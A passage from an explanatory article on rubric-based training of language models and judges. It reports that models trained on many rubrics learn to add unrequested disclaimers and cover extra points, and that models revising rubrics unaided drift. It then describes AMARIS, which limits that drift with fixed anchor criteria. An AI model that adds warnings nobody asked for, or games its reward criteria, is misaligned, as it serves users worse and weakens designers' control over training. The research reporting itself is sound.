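Much of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because the rubric for a new question contains facts about that question, and a model that can't see them has to know them already. The lessons that carry over to new questions from training on thousands of rubrics are mostly those the rubrics have in common. Here, these included covering more points and adding disclaimers, which is consistent with how the answers changed. Designers who write or generate rubrics one question at a time may therefore teach a general habit that none of the rubrics states.

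### Correcting a rubric during training

A developer who notices such a habit can revise the rubric, but the revision can introduce a new bias. *When Rubrics Backfire* found that rubric edits that pass standard validation can still lower a judge's accuracy in other areas by up to 27.9 percent, and that models trained on the judge's verdicts pick up the resulting bias. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that training can amplify even a small bias if it consistently favours the same kind of answer.

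*AMARIS* (2026) has a model examine answers during training for signs that the rubric is encouraging bad habits, such as long-windedness, and propose changes, such as a new penalty. To limit the kind of drift that Asgari and colleagues found when models revised rubrics unaided, *AMARIS* divides the criteria into an adaptive set, which the model may revise, and an anchor set, whose wording stays fixed. The anchors preserve the designers' requirements that they cover, but the revised criteria can outweigh them if those criteria carry enough points.
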